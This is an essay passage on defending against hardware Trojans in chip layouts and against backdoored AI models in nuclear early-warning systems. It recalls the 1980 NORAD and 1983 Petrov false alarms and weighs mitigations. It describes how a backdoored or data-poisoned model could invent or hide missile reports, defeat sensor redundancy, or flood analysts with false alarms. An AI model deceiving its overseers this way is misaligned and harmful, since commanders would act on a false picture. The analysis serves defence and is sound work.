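A chip designer who worries about the foundry can try to make the layout hard to alter. According to *T-TER* (2019), an attacker has to find space for the extra cells, attach them to a security-critical wire, and connect them to each other. Filling the empty space with working logic helps against large Trojans, but designers can't fill every site, and a Trojan as small as A2 needs little room. *T-TER* proposes protecting the critical wires instead, so an attacker has nowhere to attach the Trojan.

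*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest public test of such defences, which grew out of a 2023 contest. Four teams with a total of 23 chip designers tried to secure 7 nm layouts of encryption and hashing circuits, and three attackers then tried to insert Trojans. The rules were realistic because the defended circuits still had to meet every timing and manufacturing requirement. Neither side could use filler cells, which would have made both attack and defence too easy.

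The attackers found openings in even the best layouts, which is good evidence against relying on a full layout as the only defence. However, the teams worked with design files from an open-source library, not manufactured chips. A full layout may still be worthwhile if it forces an attacker to make changes large enough to find with a microscope.

### Circuits that act and models that advise

All these methods suit a circuit whose output starts or permits an action, because such a circuit has a safe state. The designer can make it do nothing when the signals disagree, so the weapon stays inert.

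A warning system has no equivalent, because a commander who sees an empty screen will conclude that no attack is under way. If a model reports missiles that don't exist, or hides real ones, the harm comes from what a person then does, and that person may have the authority to get through every lock. A president deceived by a backdoored model would give a genuine order, the crews would send the correct codes and signals, and the strong links would unlock as designed.

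On 3 June 1980, an accidental chip fault in a communications computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, put false counts of incoming missiles into messages to US command posts. Some bomber crews started their engines. Officers checked the warning sensors directly, found no sign of an attack, and stood the crews down.

Independent sensors are the best technical defence against a false picture. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars detect the missiles later in flight. An attacker would have to deceive both, or tamper with something that handles the data from both. If one model merges the satellite and radar data before anyone sees them, a backdoor in that model could undo the benefit of having two sensors. Two models from different suppliers would help less if both had been trained on the same poisoned data.

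Waiting for a second sensor also takes time. A missile can fly between continents in about half an hour, and the radars may not detect it until well into its flight. A backdoor in one sensor can hide a real attack if commanders act only when both sensors report one, or create a false alarm if they act on either report.

Human cross-checks have worked at least once in similar circumstances. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. But a saboteur can choose what a false report shows and would presumably make it plausible. Officers might also have good reason to believe a backdoored model if it had been right for years.

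Officers can check a model only if they have other information and enough time to study that information. Strategic Command's promise to keep humans in control doesn't guarantee either. Commanders could insist that analysts always have the original sensor data and practise working without the model. But there may be too much data for people to read, which is often the reason for using a model.

**Keeping acquired AI out of the decision path** is the surest protection against its backdoors. This would extend the reasoning behind the Air Force's ban on general-purpose computers in components that affect critical signals. However, it is hard to decide where the path begins. A translation model that swaps "enemy" and "ally" in an intercepted message could mislead a commander who never uses AI directly, and so could a model that chooses which satellite pictures an analyst sees.

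A ban could also cause analysts to miss a real attack that a good model would have found, and the conventional software they use instead could have backdoors of its own. A government that trains its own model has more control over it but probably still depends on other people's chips, compilers and data.

A less drastic rule would let a model add items to an analyst's list but never remove any. A backdoor could then raise false alarms, which analysts could check against the original data, but it couldn't hide an attack that the older system had detected. An attacker might still trigger hundreds of false alarms at once to keep analysts busy during a real attack.
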